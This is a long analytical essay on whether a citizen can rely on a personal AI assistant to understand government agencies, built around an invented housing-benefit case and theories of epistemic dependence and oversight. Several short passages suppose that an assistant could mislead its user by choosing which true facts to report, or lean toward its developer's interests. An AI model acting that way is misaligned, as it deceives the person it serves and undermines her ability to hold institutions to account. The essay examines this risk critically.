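# Whether an AI assistant can understand institutions on a citizen's behalf

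## The proposal that an assistant should follow institutions for the citizen

Some writers propose that each citizen have an AI assistant, meaning an AI system that serves one person. It would follow the public bodies and large firms whose decisions affect her, read what they publish, and tell her what they are doing and why. Part of the appeal is that these institutions now leave some decisions to AI systems, and few of the people affected can understand how those systems work.

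The idea is older than today's language models. The Citizens Foundation (2024), an Icelandic non-profit that builds tools for public participation, traces its version to a 2013 concept note. The note describes a woman called Alex, whose assistant tells her over breakfast about an open meeting at City Hall on cycling regulations and local planning. The foundation wanted such a system to inform people without replacing public judgement, though the two are hard to separate. Commercial versions have followed. St. Louis Magazine profiled one, Hello Citizen, in *How a St. Louis–based AI startup plans to help voters cut through boring bureaucracy*. Its founder, John Stamm, had been chief of staff to the mayor of Kansas City and thought that citizens typically see only the end result of the political process. The company's software uses public records to inform people about hundreds of issues in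 state and local government. Its intended users include government staff and businesses as well as voters.

### Why citizens rarely study institutions themselves

Anthony Downs's *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957) gives a reason why a sensible citizen might know little about her government. She should keep gathering political information only while she expects the benefit to exceed what she spends on it, which is mostly time. The benefit of voting well is roughly the difference the better government would make to her, multiplied by the chance that her vote decides the election. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the better government is worth £5,000 to her and her chance of deciding the result is one in a million. Studying the parties then earns her half a penny. Downs called the outcome rational ignorance, because staying uninformed is sensible for most citizens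 in a large democracy. Understanding the government takes even longer when AI systems make decisions, while the expected benefit stays the same. Anyone can read the written rule a clerk applies, but when a model trained on past cases sets the outcome, the rule gives only part of the answer. The rest lies in the training data, the settings and the habits of the staff who use the output, any of which may change with the next update.

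Downs made exceptions for people who enjoy being informed, expect a very close election, or want to sway their neighbours' votes or lobby the government. But he saw no general way out, because the benefits of an informed electorate are indivisible. A citizen enjoys them if enough other people do the studying, and she cannot produce them alone. Governments solve many problems of this kind by compulsion, as with taxes for defence. Compulsion fails here because it is hard to measure whether a person is well informed, or to agree on how much she ought to know. Downs thought democracies had done no more than make young people take courses in civics, government and history.

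*AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an essay drawn from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, gives everyday examples of the same limit. Most parents who care deeply about schooling lack the time to read the assigned texts, and people who care about justice generally don't know which cases their county courthouse is hearing.

An assistant seems to offer a way around the problem because it reduces the time and effort of following institutions for everyone at once and compels nobody. How much it saves depends on what it does. Downs pointed out that even free information takes time to absorb, so a system that only collected documents would leave the citizen with most of the work. She saves much more when she stops reading the documents and acts on the assistant's account of them. This is delegated comprehension, which means relying on another party to understand something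 so that one can act without understanding it oneself.

In Downs's model, persuaders gain influence over uncertain citizens by giving them only the facts that favour the persuaders' own cause, without stating anything false. Producers also out-lobby consumers, because people earn their income from one or two sources, which they watch closely, but spend it across so many areas that no single policy is worth their attention. This reasoning suggests that a company that sells decision software to benefits agencies will know benefits policy far better than the people who live on benefits.

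### What citizens stand to lose

Democracies have long lived with rational ignorance, but *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think that AI could make it more dangerous. The paper describes a slow loss of human influence, rather than the sudden takeover found in most accounts of AI risk, and this loss doesn't require any AI system to seek power. The economy, culture and the state have so far run on human labour and thinking, which has protected people in two ways. People can steer institutions openly, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Institutions also have to take some account of people because they can't function without their participation. Both protections weaken as machines become more competitive than people in one function after another.

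Kulveit and colleagues recommend AI delegates, among other remedies. These are systems that advocate faithfully for people's interests and can keep up with the competition that is displacing humans. However, Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, expects them to help only at the margin. An assistant that follows institutions is a modest kind of AI delegate.

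Recent writers set a fairly low bar for how much a citizen must understand to keep her influence. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), meaningful agency requires a practical ability, exercised through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. It does not require people to supervise every action or understand every component of a system. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) reaches a similar standard by comparison with parliaments. Citizens hand lawmaking to representatives and remain self-governing as long as they can understand, criticise and replace them, with help from journalism, courts, opposition parties and schools. For AI, this would mean that some people can build the systems, others can interpret them, and the people affected can challenge them.

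This division of labour is plausible, but it leaves open whether a machine may act as the interpreter, and what happens to people's ability to challenge when they have only the interpreter's word to rely on.

### Delegating a vote and delegating comprehension

The best-known proposals for political assistants would have them do more than read and report. In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent designed to reflect her opinions, ethical intuitions and spending preferences. Together, the agents would process and vote on every legislative proposal, and each owner could decide how much freedom to allow her agent and when to step in herself. Lavi wants to make direct democracy possible, which she thinks large societies have had to give up because nobody has time to form a view on every law. She traces the idea to a 2018 proposal by Gudiño, who later worked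 with colleagues to build "digital twins" of citizens from little more than demographic characteristics and pairwise preferences.

AI Frontiers describes a range of similar schemes that give the assistant progressively larger roles. In the simplest, the assistant advises its user on candidates, donations and ballot measures. In a more ambitious scheme, it votes on her behalf and consults her only when it cannot confidently infer her position, so a ballot could carry hundreds of items. In the most ambitious, millions of these proxies debate and legislate together.

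Both sources acknowledge that this could cause problems. Lavi worries that anyone able to plant disinformation in digital media could sway a whole population of agents at once. She also finds it nearly paradoxical that the scheme needs leaders who are powerful enough to set it up and willing to give their power away afterwards. AI Frontiers adds that a proxy may lean towards the views of the corporation that built it. Its more fundamental concern is that people form political preferences by arguing with one another, and proxies would do the arguing in their place.

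Delegated comprehension is harder for a citizen to check than a voting proxy's work. A proxy has to represent her views correctly, and she is the person best placed to notice when it doesn't. AI Frontiers suggests having the proxy guess her answer to a new question, then asking her. An assistant that follows institutions has to understand the institution correctly, and she can't check its account of an agency against her own answer, since she asked about something she didn't know.

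AI Frontiers remarks that a voter who trusts her proxy for background information might not need to do any research of her own, so a voting proxy includes delegated comprehension. But a citizen can also let an assistant do all her reading and still cast every vote herself. This makes delegated comprehension the easier proposal to accept, and probably the likelier one to spread, though her vote is then only as good as the assistant's account. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that people who outsource forming opinions to language models may end up with less coherent preferences and a weaker capacity for independent reasoning. That warning also applies to a citizen who casts her own votes but leaves the reading to an assistant.

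### A tenant and a housing-benefit agency

In an invented case, a housing-benefit agency uses an AI system to set each tenant's monthly payment. The system takes the tenant's rent, household details and income records, estimates what she will earn over the coming months, and sets the payment from that estimate. Caseworkers can override it but seldom do. The agency publishes its rules and a yearly audit, and sends every tenant a decision letter.

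One tenant works irregular shifts in a warehouse. Her monthly payment falls from £610 to £490, and the letter says this is because her expected income has changed. She has an assistant, which a private company (the developer) trains, runs and can alter. With her permission, the assistant reads her letters, the rules and the audits. It reports that the agency's system has treated two weeks of holiday overtime as regular earnings.

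She has now received testimony, meaning that she believes something because another party told her. To understand it, she would have to grasp why it is so, well enough to explain it, apply it to new cases and notice when it no longer holds. She would show understanding if she could say how the agency is likely to treat a neighbour with seasonal work, or if she realised, after the agency replaced its system, that the old explanation was out of date. As long as only the assistant has the supporting reasons, she is in the position that the philosopher John Hardwig calls epistemic dependence.

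There are at least three things she might want to know:

- Did the agency decide my case wrongly?
- Why does the agency decide as it does?
- Should it decide that way?

Pay slips and a published rule may be enough to settle whether the agency made a mistake in her case. A successful appeal would benefit her alone, bringing back £120 a month, or £1,440 over a year, without anyone else having to appeal, so she has little reason to remain rationally ignorant.

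The agency's reasons for deciding as it does concern every tenant's case. Auditors may have criticised it for overpaying, and it may have responded by choosing a system that tends to overestimate income, with most of the mistakes affecting people with irregular wages. The tenant could win her appeal without learning this, and the agency could correct her payment but repeat the error with the next warehouse worker. She might also receive the right amount and still want to know how the agency arrived at it.

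Whether the agency should decide that way depends partly on values. Someone has to judge how much underpayment of irregular earners is acceptable in order to overpay fewer people, and no file can settle that. An assistant could explain who gains and who loses under each policy. If it also chooses between the policies, it is close to being a voting proxy.

Downs's argument applies most strongly to the questions about the agency's reasons and its policy, because any improvement would be spread across all tenants and taxpayers. An assistant that takes little time or money to use could therefore make the most difference on these questions, but the tenant also has the least reason to spend an evening checking its answers to them.

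### Oversight and accountability

Overseeing an institution means finding out what it does, judging it, and being able to make it change. The assistant plainly helps with finding out. For judging the agency and making it change, the tenant depends on someone with standing to hold it to account.

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defined that relation narrowly enough to test. An actor, such as an official or an agency, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The later *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* keeps this structure, starting with an obligation to explain and moving on to debate between forum and actor.

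Scholars have disputed whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Bovens includes them because the possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from giving out information without commitment. These consequences can be fines, a resignation or just bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may still get results, because parliament can press the minister, who can press the agency. The forum also need not be the actor's principal, the party on whose behalf the actor works. A court can hold the agency to account without having delegated anything to it.

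On this definition, transparency is not enough for accountability, because publishing information does not oblige anyone to answer a particular forum's questions. The invented agency publishes its rules and audits, and the assistant reads them with unusual diligence, but the agency does not have to explain itself to the assistant. If a tribunal hears the tenant's appeal, the agency must justify itself there and may lose. The assistant's work can then help her, provided it has given her the right grounds to argue.

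The same test applies to the developer, which chooses how the assistant reads and what the assistant reports, and can change both overnight. The tenant can impose some consequence by cancelling her subscription, but she would first have to notice that something was wrong, and she took on the assistant because she could not follow the agency herself. Like the persuaders in Downs's model, a developer could influence her by choosing which true facts to report.

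So the proposal depends on whether the tenant can hand over the understanding of an institution and still oversee it, and on who gets the power if she hands that understanding over.

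## Whether understanding can be passed on or held jointly

When the tenant accepts her assistant's report, she comes to believe something about the agency without the evidence for it. Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that such beliefs can be rational. He held many himself, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because its carburettor needed rebuilding.

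### Believing on the assistant's word

Hardwig's argument involves two people, A and B, and a claim, p. A has looked into the matter and has evidence for p. B has not, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. Hardwig holds that this gives B a good reason to believe p as well. In the housing-benefit case, B is the tenant, A is the assistant, and p is the claim that the agency's system treated two weeks of holiday overtime as regular earnings. The tenant's reasons for relying on the assistant might be that it had access to her letter and the rules, and that its earlier reports turned out to be right.

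Those reasons are about the assistant, and Hardwig denies that they are evidence for p. The case against the agency gets no stronger when the tenant learns that her assistant has evidence. He adds that B's reasons have no force against a second expert who disagrees with A. If a caseworker insists that the system left the overtime out, the tenant can't answer him by saying how reliable her assistant is. She can rationally believe the report without knowing the assistant's own grounds, such as the pay slips and the published rule, but she needs them to argue against him.

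B may also be badly placed to check A. She may not have done the inquiry, may not be competent to do it, may be unable to judge how good A's evidence is, and may not even understand that evidence. Hardwig put himself in the worst position on relativity, because he had struggled with first-year calculus and couldn't read the work that supports the theory. For the overtime claim, the tenant faces only the first obstacle, because she could compare her pay slips with the agency's estimate but hasn't. But if the assistant tells her that the agency chose a system that overestimates irregular incomes, and cites the error rates in an audit, she may face all four obstacles.

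Hardwig thinks B's belief is rational even in this position. Any complex society knows far more than one person can check, and it would be paradoxical if people's beliefs became less rational as their society learned more.

Hardwig considers whether a responsible layperson should follow Kant's advice to think for herself. He grants that she could do so on some topics of her choice, but if she tried it on every topic, she would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Deferring to experts is therefore often more rational. He accepts the awkward consequence that she may have to give up an objection that still seems good to her, because only the experts can judge whether it is.

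This is a problem for oversight, because the agency has experts too. By this argument alone, the tenant should defer to the people who built the payment system. But Hardwig makes an exception for experts who have an interest in the outcome, are lying, or are covering for their colleagues. He notes that such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments directly. The tenant can reasonably suspect an agency that is defending its own decision, so she need not defer to it. The same exception would apply to her assistant if its developer had something to gain from what it reports. When experts disagree and she has no way to rank them, Hardwig thinks she must suspend judgement or admit that she is choosing on a non-rational basis.

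The tenant could ask someone else about her assistant, such as a welfare-rights adviser or a second assistant. Hardwig compares this to asking several doctors about a cardiologist. She would still depend on experts, through a longer chain, because she would be relying on someone else's reasons for trusting the assistant. Hardwig grants that this refines her reliance, and an adviser who has seen the assistant mishandle other benefit cases would be worth asking. But she then needs reasons to trust the adviser, and without knowing what the experts know, she will catch only the more obvious frauds.

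The premise that B has good reasons to think A did the work is probably harder to meet when A is an assistant than when A is a doctor. Patients can ask about a doctor's training and reputation, but a well-written report on the agency looks much the same whether the assistant worked through the whole audit or only its summary.

### Why many philosophers treat understanding differently

Hardwig's formula is about belief and knowledge. He imagines an eminent physicist telling him that a quark is a fundamental particle when he has no idea what a quark is. Even if he then knew this, he wouldn't understand it.

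Many philosophers think this gap is general. Boyd (2017), in *Testifying Understanding*, quotes several of them before disagreeing. Linda Zagzebski holds that one person can't give understanding to another, except in the indirect sense that a good teacher can recreate the conditions that produce it, and that learners have to work it out in their own minds. Duncan Pritchard imagines telling his young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy has no conception of how wiring could start a fire, so he doesn't understand why the house burned down, even though he has heard the correct cause from someone who knows it.

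Alison Hills explains the difference by treating understanding as a set of abilities, which a listener can't acquire just by believing what she hears. Malfatti (2019), in *On Understanding and Testimony*, gives the example of someone learning backstroke, who can sit by the pool, understand every instruction and trust the instructor completely, and still not be able to swim.

*Understanding Why* (Hills, 2016) lists six abilities that go with understanding why something is so. The table applies them to the tenant's reduced payment, assuming she has read the assistant's report once and believes it.

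| Ability | The tenant after reading the report |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Yes. The report is short and concerns her own wages. |
| Explain the matter in her own words | Yes. She can tell a friend that the agency mistook holiday overtime for normal pay. |
| Work out the result from the cause | Yes, provided she knows that a higher expected income means a lower payment. |
| Work out the result from the cause in a similar case | Partly. She can predict a cut for a neighbour whose seasonal wages the system treats as permanent. She may not realise that an unusually quiet month could lead to an overpayment. |
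| Give the cause when told the result | Yes, though she may only be remembering what she read. |
| Give the cause when told the result in a similar case | Probably not. If a neighbour's payment falls she will suspect overtime, when the cause might be a change in his rent or household. |

She does fairly well. The two abilities that concern similar cases are the most informative, because she can't pass those tests from memory, and she has trouble with them. She gets the neighbour's reduced payment wrong because she has heard of only one cause. But understanding comes in degrees, and she seems to have some understanding of what happened to her.

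Hills's list doesn't directly test whether the tenant would notice that an explanation had gone out of date, but Stephen Grimm's account comes closer. He describes grasping a system as being able to anticipate how a change in one part would alter the others. If the agency replaced its income model, the tenant would need to know which part of the old model had produced the mistake, and a sentence about overtime doesn't give her that.

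She does much worse on the agency's reasons, where her position is close to that of the boy who has heard about the wiring. Suppose the assistant correctly tells her that the agency chose its system because its auditors had complained about overpayments. She can follow this and repeat it, but she would have little idea what the agency would have bought if the auditors had complained about delays instead. Nor could she tell whether some other odd pattern in its decisions was a response to auditors, a software fault or a change in the law.

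### Replies from those who think understanding can be conveyed

Boyd thinks the usual view comes from looking only at hard examples, such as quantum mechanics. If a friend says she left home early because there were roadworks and she wanted to beat the traffic, the listener understands straight away. So does someone who is told that you play Pong, the early video game, by moving the paddle to hit the square. Listeners still have to grasp how the pieces of information connect, but they do so as they take in the words.

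How easy something is to understand also depends on the person. In another of Boyd's examples, an experienced boxer learns that fighting a left-hander is like fighting a right-hander, except that she must counter the left hand instead of the right. That may be all she needs, because she can fit it into what she already understands. A novice given the same advice would still need a lot of practice.

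Malfatti holds that understanding something means fitting it into what one already believes. A fact that someone doesn't understand may be one she couldn't have predicted, may contradict her other beliefs, or may be isolated from them, so that she can't reason with it. The agency's letter said the tenant's expected income had changed, which contradicted her belief that her wages hadn't. The assistant's report resolves the contradiction with one new fact about overtime. A sentence about auditors is more likely to stay isolated, because she has few beliefs about how agencies buy software.

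Hazlett's *Understanding and Testimony* questions whether there is a special problem about understanding. Suppose an adult hears that faulty wiring caused a fire but can't see how it could. Hazlett, citing Paulina Sliwa, thinks she might just as naturally say that she doesn't really *know* why the house burned down. If so, the example doesn't show a speaker passing on knowledge but not understanding. He also denies that understanding consists of abilities, since people's ability to explain climate change, for example, results from their understanding of it.

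Even if understanding did consist of abilities, words might still convey it. Hazlett describes the chef Jacques Pépin's method for testing meat, in which the cook touches a finger to the thumb and feels how firm the muscle below the thumb becomes. Each finger matches a different degree of doneness. A listener can use the method correctly without practice. Grimm seems to hold both that understanding is an ability and that testimony can transmit it, since Hazlett cites him for each view.

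Hazlett's remarks on conversation bear most directly on the design of an assistant. Explaining is often more cooperative than philosophers tend to picture testimony, with one person asserting something and another believing it. It can include comparisons, questions in both directions and some argument. He borrows the example of a father who won't say whether his daughter is an introvert or an extrovert. Instead, the father says that she steals the show at dinner parties but finds them exhausting, and the listener gradually gets a picture of her that neither label would have given. The tenant could likewise ask whether the system would have counted a Christmas bonus, and the assistant could ask her to guess before answering. A few exchanges like that might give her the abilities she lacked in the table, though only experiments can show how much people learn this way.

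Zagzebski might not object to any of this, since a good teacher does much the same. Both sides agree that the listener has to do some of the work, and part of their dispute is about whether the result counts as testimony. The tenant needs to know how much work is left for her after the assistant has spoken.

The argument that understanding can't be conveyed has little force when the question is whether the agency decided her case wrongly. She knows her own job and has her pay slips, and the error is simple, so this is easy understanding in Boyd's sense.

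The agency's reasons seem harder to pass on. Boyd concedes that testimony presumably can't always convey difficult understanding, and he gives whole subjects as a typical case because they contain so much information. How an agency balances auditors, budgets and software suppliers seems to belong in this category. She might come to understand it through long conversations with the assistant, but they would take up evenings that, on Downs's argument, she has little reason to spend this way.

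These arguments do little to settle whether the agency *should* decide as it does. Hardwig limits his argument to claims for which there is evidence, and Hazlett sets moral understanding aside because it raises further questions. If the tenant took the assistant's word on how much underpayment is tolerable, she would be relying on moral testimony, and philosophers who readily accept ordinary testimony often object to that.

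In *Do We Deserve Credit for Everything We Understand?*, Malfatti (2021) argues that people can depend on others for understanding in the same two ways that they depend on them for knowledge. She illustrates the first with a stranger at an airport who tells a passenger that the gate has changed, and the passenger then reads the screen. The passenger owes her knowledge to the stranger, but it now rests on what she saw herself. In the second example, a pillar blocks a theatregoer's view, and the woman in the next seat whispers that Othello has just killed Desdemona. His belief continues to rest on what she saw.

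If the assistant's report directs the tenant to check her pay slips, she is like the passenger, and she would still have her grounds for belief even if the developer shut the assistant down the next day. She is like the theatregoer when it comes to the agency's reasons, because her belief about them is only as reliable as the assistant's reading of the audits. If that reading was wrong, she has no grounds of her own.

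### Whether the tenant and her assistant could understand as a pair

Perhaps it doesn't matter that the tenant doesn't understand alone. Hardwig discusses a physics article with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting data. Many of the authors wouldn't know how the team arrived at a given number in the article. Hardwig says that either a person can know something vicariously, without having the evidence for it or perhaps even fully understanding it, or only the team as a whole knows it.

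In *Group Understanding*, Boyd asks whether a group can understand something. On what he calls a deflationary account, a group understands when all or most of its members do. This can't help the tenant, because she and the assistant would understand the agency as a group only if both of them did, and then she wouldn't need the group.

Boyd has his own objections to the deflationary account. He imagines two historians, one who thinks invading tribes brought down Rome and another who blames corrupt government. Both causes were real and either would have been enough, so each historian partly understands why Rome fell. But together they can't offer a consistent explanation, so Boyd concludes that they don't understand it as a group.

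The other difficulty is how to count members' beliefs when deciding what a group understands. Suppose the agency chose its system because of a critical audit and a cheap contract. One tenant accepts only the audit as a reason, another only the contract, and a third accepts both. A majority accepts each reason, so the group appears to have the full explanation. But only one tenant believes the full explanation, so the group lacks it if a majority must believe all of it. Boyd adapts this puzzle from Philip Pettit's work on group belief.

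On an inflationary account, whether a group understands something doesn't depend solely on whether its members do, so a group can have understanding that no single member has. Boyd then has to explain how a group can grasp something when nobody in it does, which he calls the problem of distributed grasping. He compares it to four friends holding a rope to pull a man out of a river when none of them could have held it alone. He suggests that a group similarly grasps an explanation when the claim and the reasons for it are somewhere in the group, and its members rely on one another to put them together. Each member also has to recognise that she is contributing to a shared goal and couldn't reach it alone.

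Boyd compares two car repair shops whose mechanics are equally skilled. In one, the specialists in brakes, wheels and engines trust each other and work in sequence. In the other, they distrust each other, barely communicate and keep rechecking each other's work. Both shops usually fix the cars. According to Boyd, only the first shop can explain a noise caused by the brakes and the alignment together, so only the first understands it.

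The reliance has to be mutual. If one of the friends at the river is a bodybuilder who could do all the pulling alone, he, rather than the group, has hold of the rope. Boyd makes the same point about a class project that one student completes alone.

When the tenant reads a finished report about the agency's reasons, she resembles the idle students, but she can contribute more to explaining her own case. She may be the only one who knows that she was covering for colleagues on holiday and that the extra shifts have ended, while the assistant knows how the rule defines regular earnings. Neither could explain the error without the other, which looks like the mutual reliance that Boyd requires, provided that an assistant can recognise a shared goal. The pair therefore has the best claim to joint understanding of her own case, where she needs it least because she could come to understand that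 case by herself.

Boyd's account also fits poorly with oversight. He treats trust as part of what makes the good repair shop a group that understands, and constant rechecking as a symptom of what is wrong with the bad one. A tenant who kept checking her assistant's work would make the pair more like the bad shop, even if her checks caught mistakes. Boyd could reply that the bad shop's real fault is poor communication, and that occasional checks do no harm. Still, the tenant and her assistant could meet his conditions even if she had no way to notice when the assistant was wrong.

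In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that a tool can become part of one person's mind. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook to help him remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address as someone else would recall it, and Clark and Chalmers say he believed the museum was there even before he looked. They count the entry as a belief because Otto uses the notebook constantly, can easily get at its contents, and automatically accepts what he finds there. They are less certain that he must also have consciously endorsed the entry in the past.

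An assistant on the tenant's phone could readily meet the conditions of constant use and easy access. She could also come to accept its reports automatically, though someone trying to oversee an agency has good reason not to. The assistant fails the condition of earlier endorsement, because she has never seen the audits it describes. Otto also controlled the contents of his notebook because he wrote it himself, whereas the developer can change what the assistant will say.

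Even if the assistant met every condition, the notebook example would show only that the tenant has more beliefs. Hills's tests are about what a person can do with a belief, and Otto's notebook does no reasoning. A defender of the extended mind could answer that an assistant does reason, and that its reasoning becomes the tenant's when she and the assistant are closely enough coupled. But if the assistant were part of her mind, she could no longer treat it as a separate source that might be mistaken or biased. She would then lose the suspicion that an expert has an interest in the matter, which Hardwig thought could entitle her to refuse to defer.

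### Whether the assistant has to understand anything

So far the assistant has stood in for A, the expert with good reasons, but it may have no such reasons. Boyd's working definition of testimony requires the speaker to have whatever the hearer is supposed to acquire, so an assistant without understanding could not give the tenant any through testimony.

Malfatti (2019), in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, offers a counterexample to this requirement. Lilith, a high school science teacher, privately believes that global warming is natural. The principal asks her to give a seminar on climate change, so she studies the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and accurately explains the link between greenhouse gases and warming. Malfatti argues that a teacher in this position can give her students an understanding of climate change that she lacks herself, as long as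 she understands the theory, even if she doesn't believe it. Understanding the theory means knowing what it claims and how its claims are connected, drawing the right inferences from it and applying it to what people observe.

On this view the assistant wouldn't have to believe anything about the agency either, which avoids the hard question of whether machines can have beliefs. It would still need a good command of the explanation it gives. Lilith can tell her students what the theory implies about a case that wasn't in her reading, but an assistant that had only reproduced sentences from an audit might not be able to do that.

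*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reviews the evidence on what language models can do. A model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold conversations. Millière and Buckner reject some critics' inference that a model therefore only predicts text. They call this the redescription fallacy, because it mistakes the task that shaped a model for a full description of what the model can do. They cite a study in which researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity, after which the model became worse at matching verbs to subjects. This is strong evidence that the model had been using the information. But small changes in a task's wording can make a model's performance collapse, which suggests that some successes come from superficial patterns.

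The result about verbs concerns grammar, which is very different from knowing how a benefits agency works. The distinction between performance and competence is more useful to the tenant. One correct report is performance. She can get better evidence of competence by changing the details and seeing whether the answer changes as it should. For example, she could ask what the agency would have done if she had worked the overtime in every month of the year. She can do this for her own case because she has some idea of the right answers, but someone else would have to test answers about the agency's reasons.

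Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, is more sceptical. Hila distinguishes reliable justification, where what a source says is usually true, from reflective justification, where the source has reasons it has reflected on. According to Hila, language models have only the first kind and pass on information that people have already justified. Someone who relies on a model may form true beliefs, but the convenience discourages her from understanding them, and if enough people do the same, society produces less reflective knowledge.

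This is a fair description of an assistant that quotes the agency's published rules, because people wrote those rules and can defend them. It fits the overtime claim less well, because nobody had worked out why this tenant's payment fell until the assistant compared her letter with her pay records. Hardwig's chain has to end with someone who has the evidence, and here it ends with the assistant, unless the tenant checks the records herself.

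The tenant might still be entitled to rely on the assistant. People trust thermometers, which have no reasons for their readings, because they have good evidence that thermometers are accurate. Treating the assistant the same way would replace Hardwig's formula with a simpler one, in which B has good reasons to believe that A is usually right about such matters. The assistant wouldn't need to understand, but the tenant would need a record of its accuracy on benefit cases, preferably one that was still valid after the developer's latest update. A good record on simple payment errors would be weak evidence of how well it explains an agency's motives.

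Treating the assistant as an instrument means giving up part of what people get from testimony. Hazlett identifies three marks of testimony: the hearer's belief depends on how credible she finds the speaker, she may refer anyone who asks for further grounds to the speaker, and she may blame the speaker if the claim is wrong. The tenant's belief in the report depends on how credible she finds her assistant, and she can refer a tribunal to the assistant, which may be able to produce the relevant rule and pay slip. Blame is harder to place, because resenting software achieves nothing, and the developer has probably never seen her file and did not itself tell her anything about the agency. If her appeal fails because the report was wrong, she will have relied on it much as she would on an adviser's word, but with no adviser to answer for the mistake. Only the developer could take on that role,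 and it would have to accept responsibility for reports that nobody on its staff has read.

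## Which parts of oversight need the citizen's own understanding

Citizens already oversee institutions through journalists, unions, parties and courts, and few people would say they have given up their share in democracy by doing so. An assistant is another such helper, so we can ask why it is reasonable to rely on the older ones and what they leave for the citizen to do.

### Inspections and complaints

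McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, tried to explain why the United States Congress seemed to put so little effort into supervising federal agencies. They distinguished police-patrol oversight, in which Congress inspects some of an agency's work on its own initiative to look for violations, from fire-alarm oversight, in which it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, complain and seek a remedy, then waits for complaints. Patrols use up time on decisions that nobody minds and may still miss the bad ones, so what looks like neglect may be a sensible preference for alarms. This explanation is incomplete, because Congress also does a good deal of oversight that no complaint prompted.

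Alarms spare legislators most of the work of understanding an agency, but somebody close to the decision has to notice the harm. The warehouse worker noticed because her payment fell by £120. If the system had underpaid her from the first month, she would have had no earlier payment to compare. An assistant could catch that kind of error by checking every payment against the published rule, which would make something like a police patrol practical for one person. But she would receive the result as an alarm from a third party, and would have to decide whether to believe it.

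Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, points out that what interested groups tell Congress about a regulation isn't necessarily credible, because the winners and losers tend to have more extreme preferences than either Congress or the agency. An organised group has some reason to be truthful, since it expects to deal with Congress again and wants to protect its reputation. An unorganised group has no such reputation and must spend effort just to learn what the agency's proposal would do. Most tenants are unorganised. AI assistants could make it much easier for them to find out what the agency is doing, but wouldn't give them a reputation that makes officials listen.

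### Learning from a speaker one cannot check

*Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) is about how a legislature can learn from an alarm when inspecting the agency directly would cost too much. Lupia and McCubbins say that delegation becomes abdication when the agency knows so much more than the legislators that they can't tell its helpful actions from its harmful ones. The legislators may keep every power to reward and punish, but they don't know when to use it. The tenant would be in the same position if she couldn't tell a good report from a bad one.

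In the model, an agency proposes a new policy, and the legislature accepts it or keeps the existing one. An informant, who may lie, first tells the legislature whether the proposal is better or worse for it. With some probability, a verifier then reveals the truth, and an informant caught lying is penalized. The legislature can also spend resources on its own investigation before deciding. Four things help it learn from the informant: a penalty for lying, a chance of verification, similar preferences, and observable actions that use up resources. Except in extreme cases, none is necessary or sufficient alone, but a legislature with none of them learns nothing from the informant.

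The expected penalty for a lie is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that verification exposes the lie. Suppose, with made-up figures, that an informant would gain £20 from a lie and pay £1,000 if exposed. A 1 per cent chance of exposure makes the expected penalty £10, which is less than the gain, while a 5 per cent chance raises it to £50, which is enough to deter the lie. But even at 5 per cent, an informant who would gain £100 would still lie. The listener has therefore learned only that small lies aren't worthwhile, and she should stay careful when the informant has a lot to gain.

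The time and money spent on an action give a different kind of information. If an agency has to spend both to propose a change, legislators can infer that the change is large enough to justify spending them. Similarly, a charity that spends months on a test case shows that the case matters to it. Assistants weaken this signal. An official can learn very little about how serious a problem is from a complaint that software drafted in a few seconds, and if every tenant's assistant sends one, the serious complaints may be harder to find.

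Lupia and McCubbins later extended the model to ordinary voters in their book *The Democratic Dilemma*. *Models from: The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia 2004) describes a voter who must choose between two options after hearing a speaker's advice. Without outside forces such as penalties, the speaker can persuade her only if she thinks he may know something she doesn't and more likely than not shares her interests.

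A simple case shows why. Suppose the two options are equally likely to be the better one for her. There is a 60 per cent chance that the speaker knows which is better, and an 80 per cent chance that he shares her interests. A knowledgeable speaker tells the truth if he shares her interests and lies if he doesn't, while an ignorant one is right half the time. His advice is then right 68 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5), so she should follow it. If the chance of shared interests drops to 40 per cent, his advice is right only 44 per cent of the time, so she would do better to toss a coin. If he were then more likely to know the better option, his advice would be right even less often, because he could mislead her more often.

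A voter who is persuaded by a speaker may still choose badly. To choose well, she must already know enough, have correct beliefs about the speaker, or be protected by an institution that makes it against his interest to mislead her.

Lupia and McCubbins tested these predictions in the laboratory. Subjects heard an adviser say "heads" or "tails" and earned a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. Hidden rolls of a die determined whether the adviser knew the result and whether he gained when the subject was right or when she was wrong. In some trials the experimenters added verification, penalties for lying or a charge for speaking. Lupia concludes from these and other experiments that people can, in a range of conditions, choose competently without knowing the details. But an experimenter can reveal the result of a coin toss a moment later, while the tenant may never find out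 whether a report about the agency's motives was true.

In a telephone survey, they also asked 1,464 people whether spending money on prisons was a good idea. Four-fifths of them were first told that a talk-show host, either Rush Limbaugh or Phil Donahue, supported or opposed it. The host's view had the most influence on people who thought he knew about the subject and usually agreed with him. Ideology mattered less once the researchers accounted for these two perceptions. These results describe whom people believe, and people sometimes believe someone they shouldn't.

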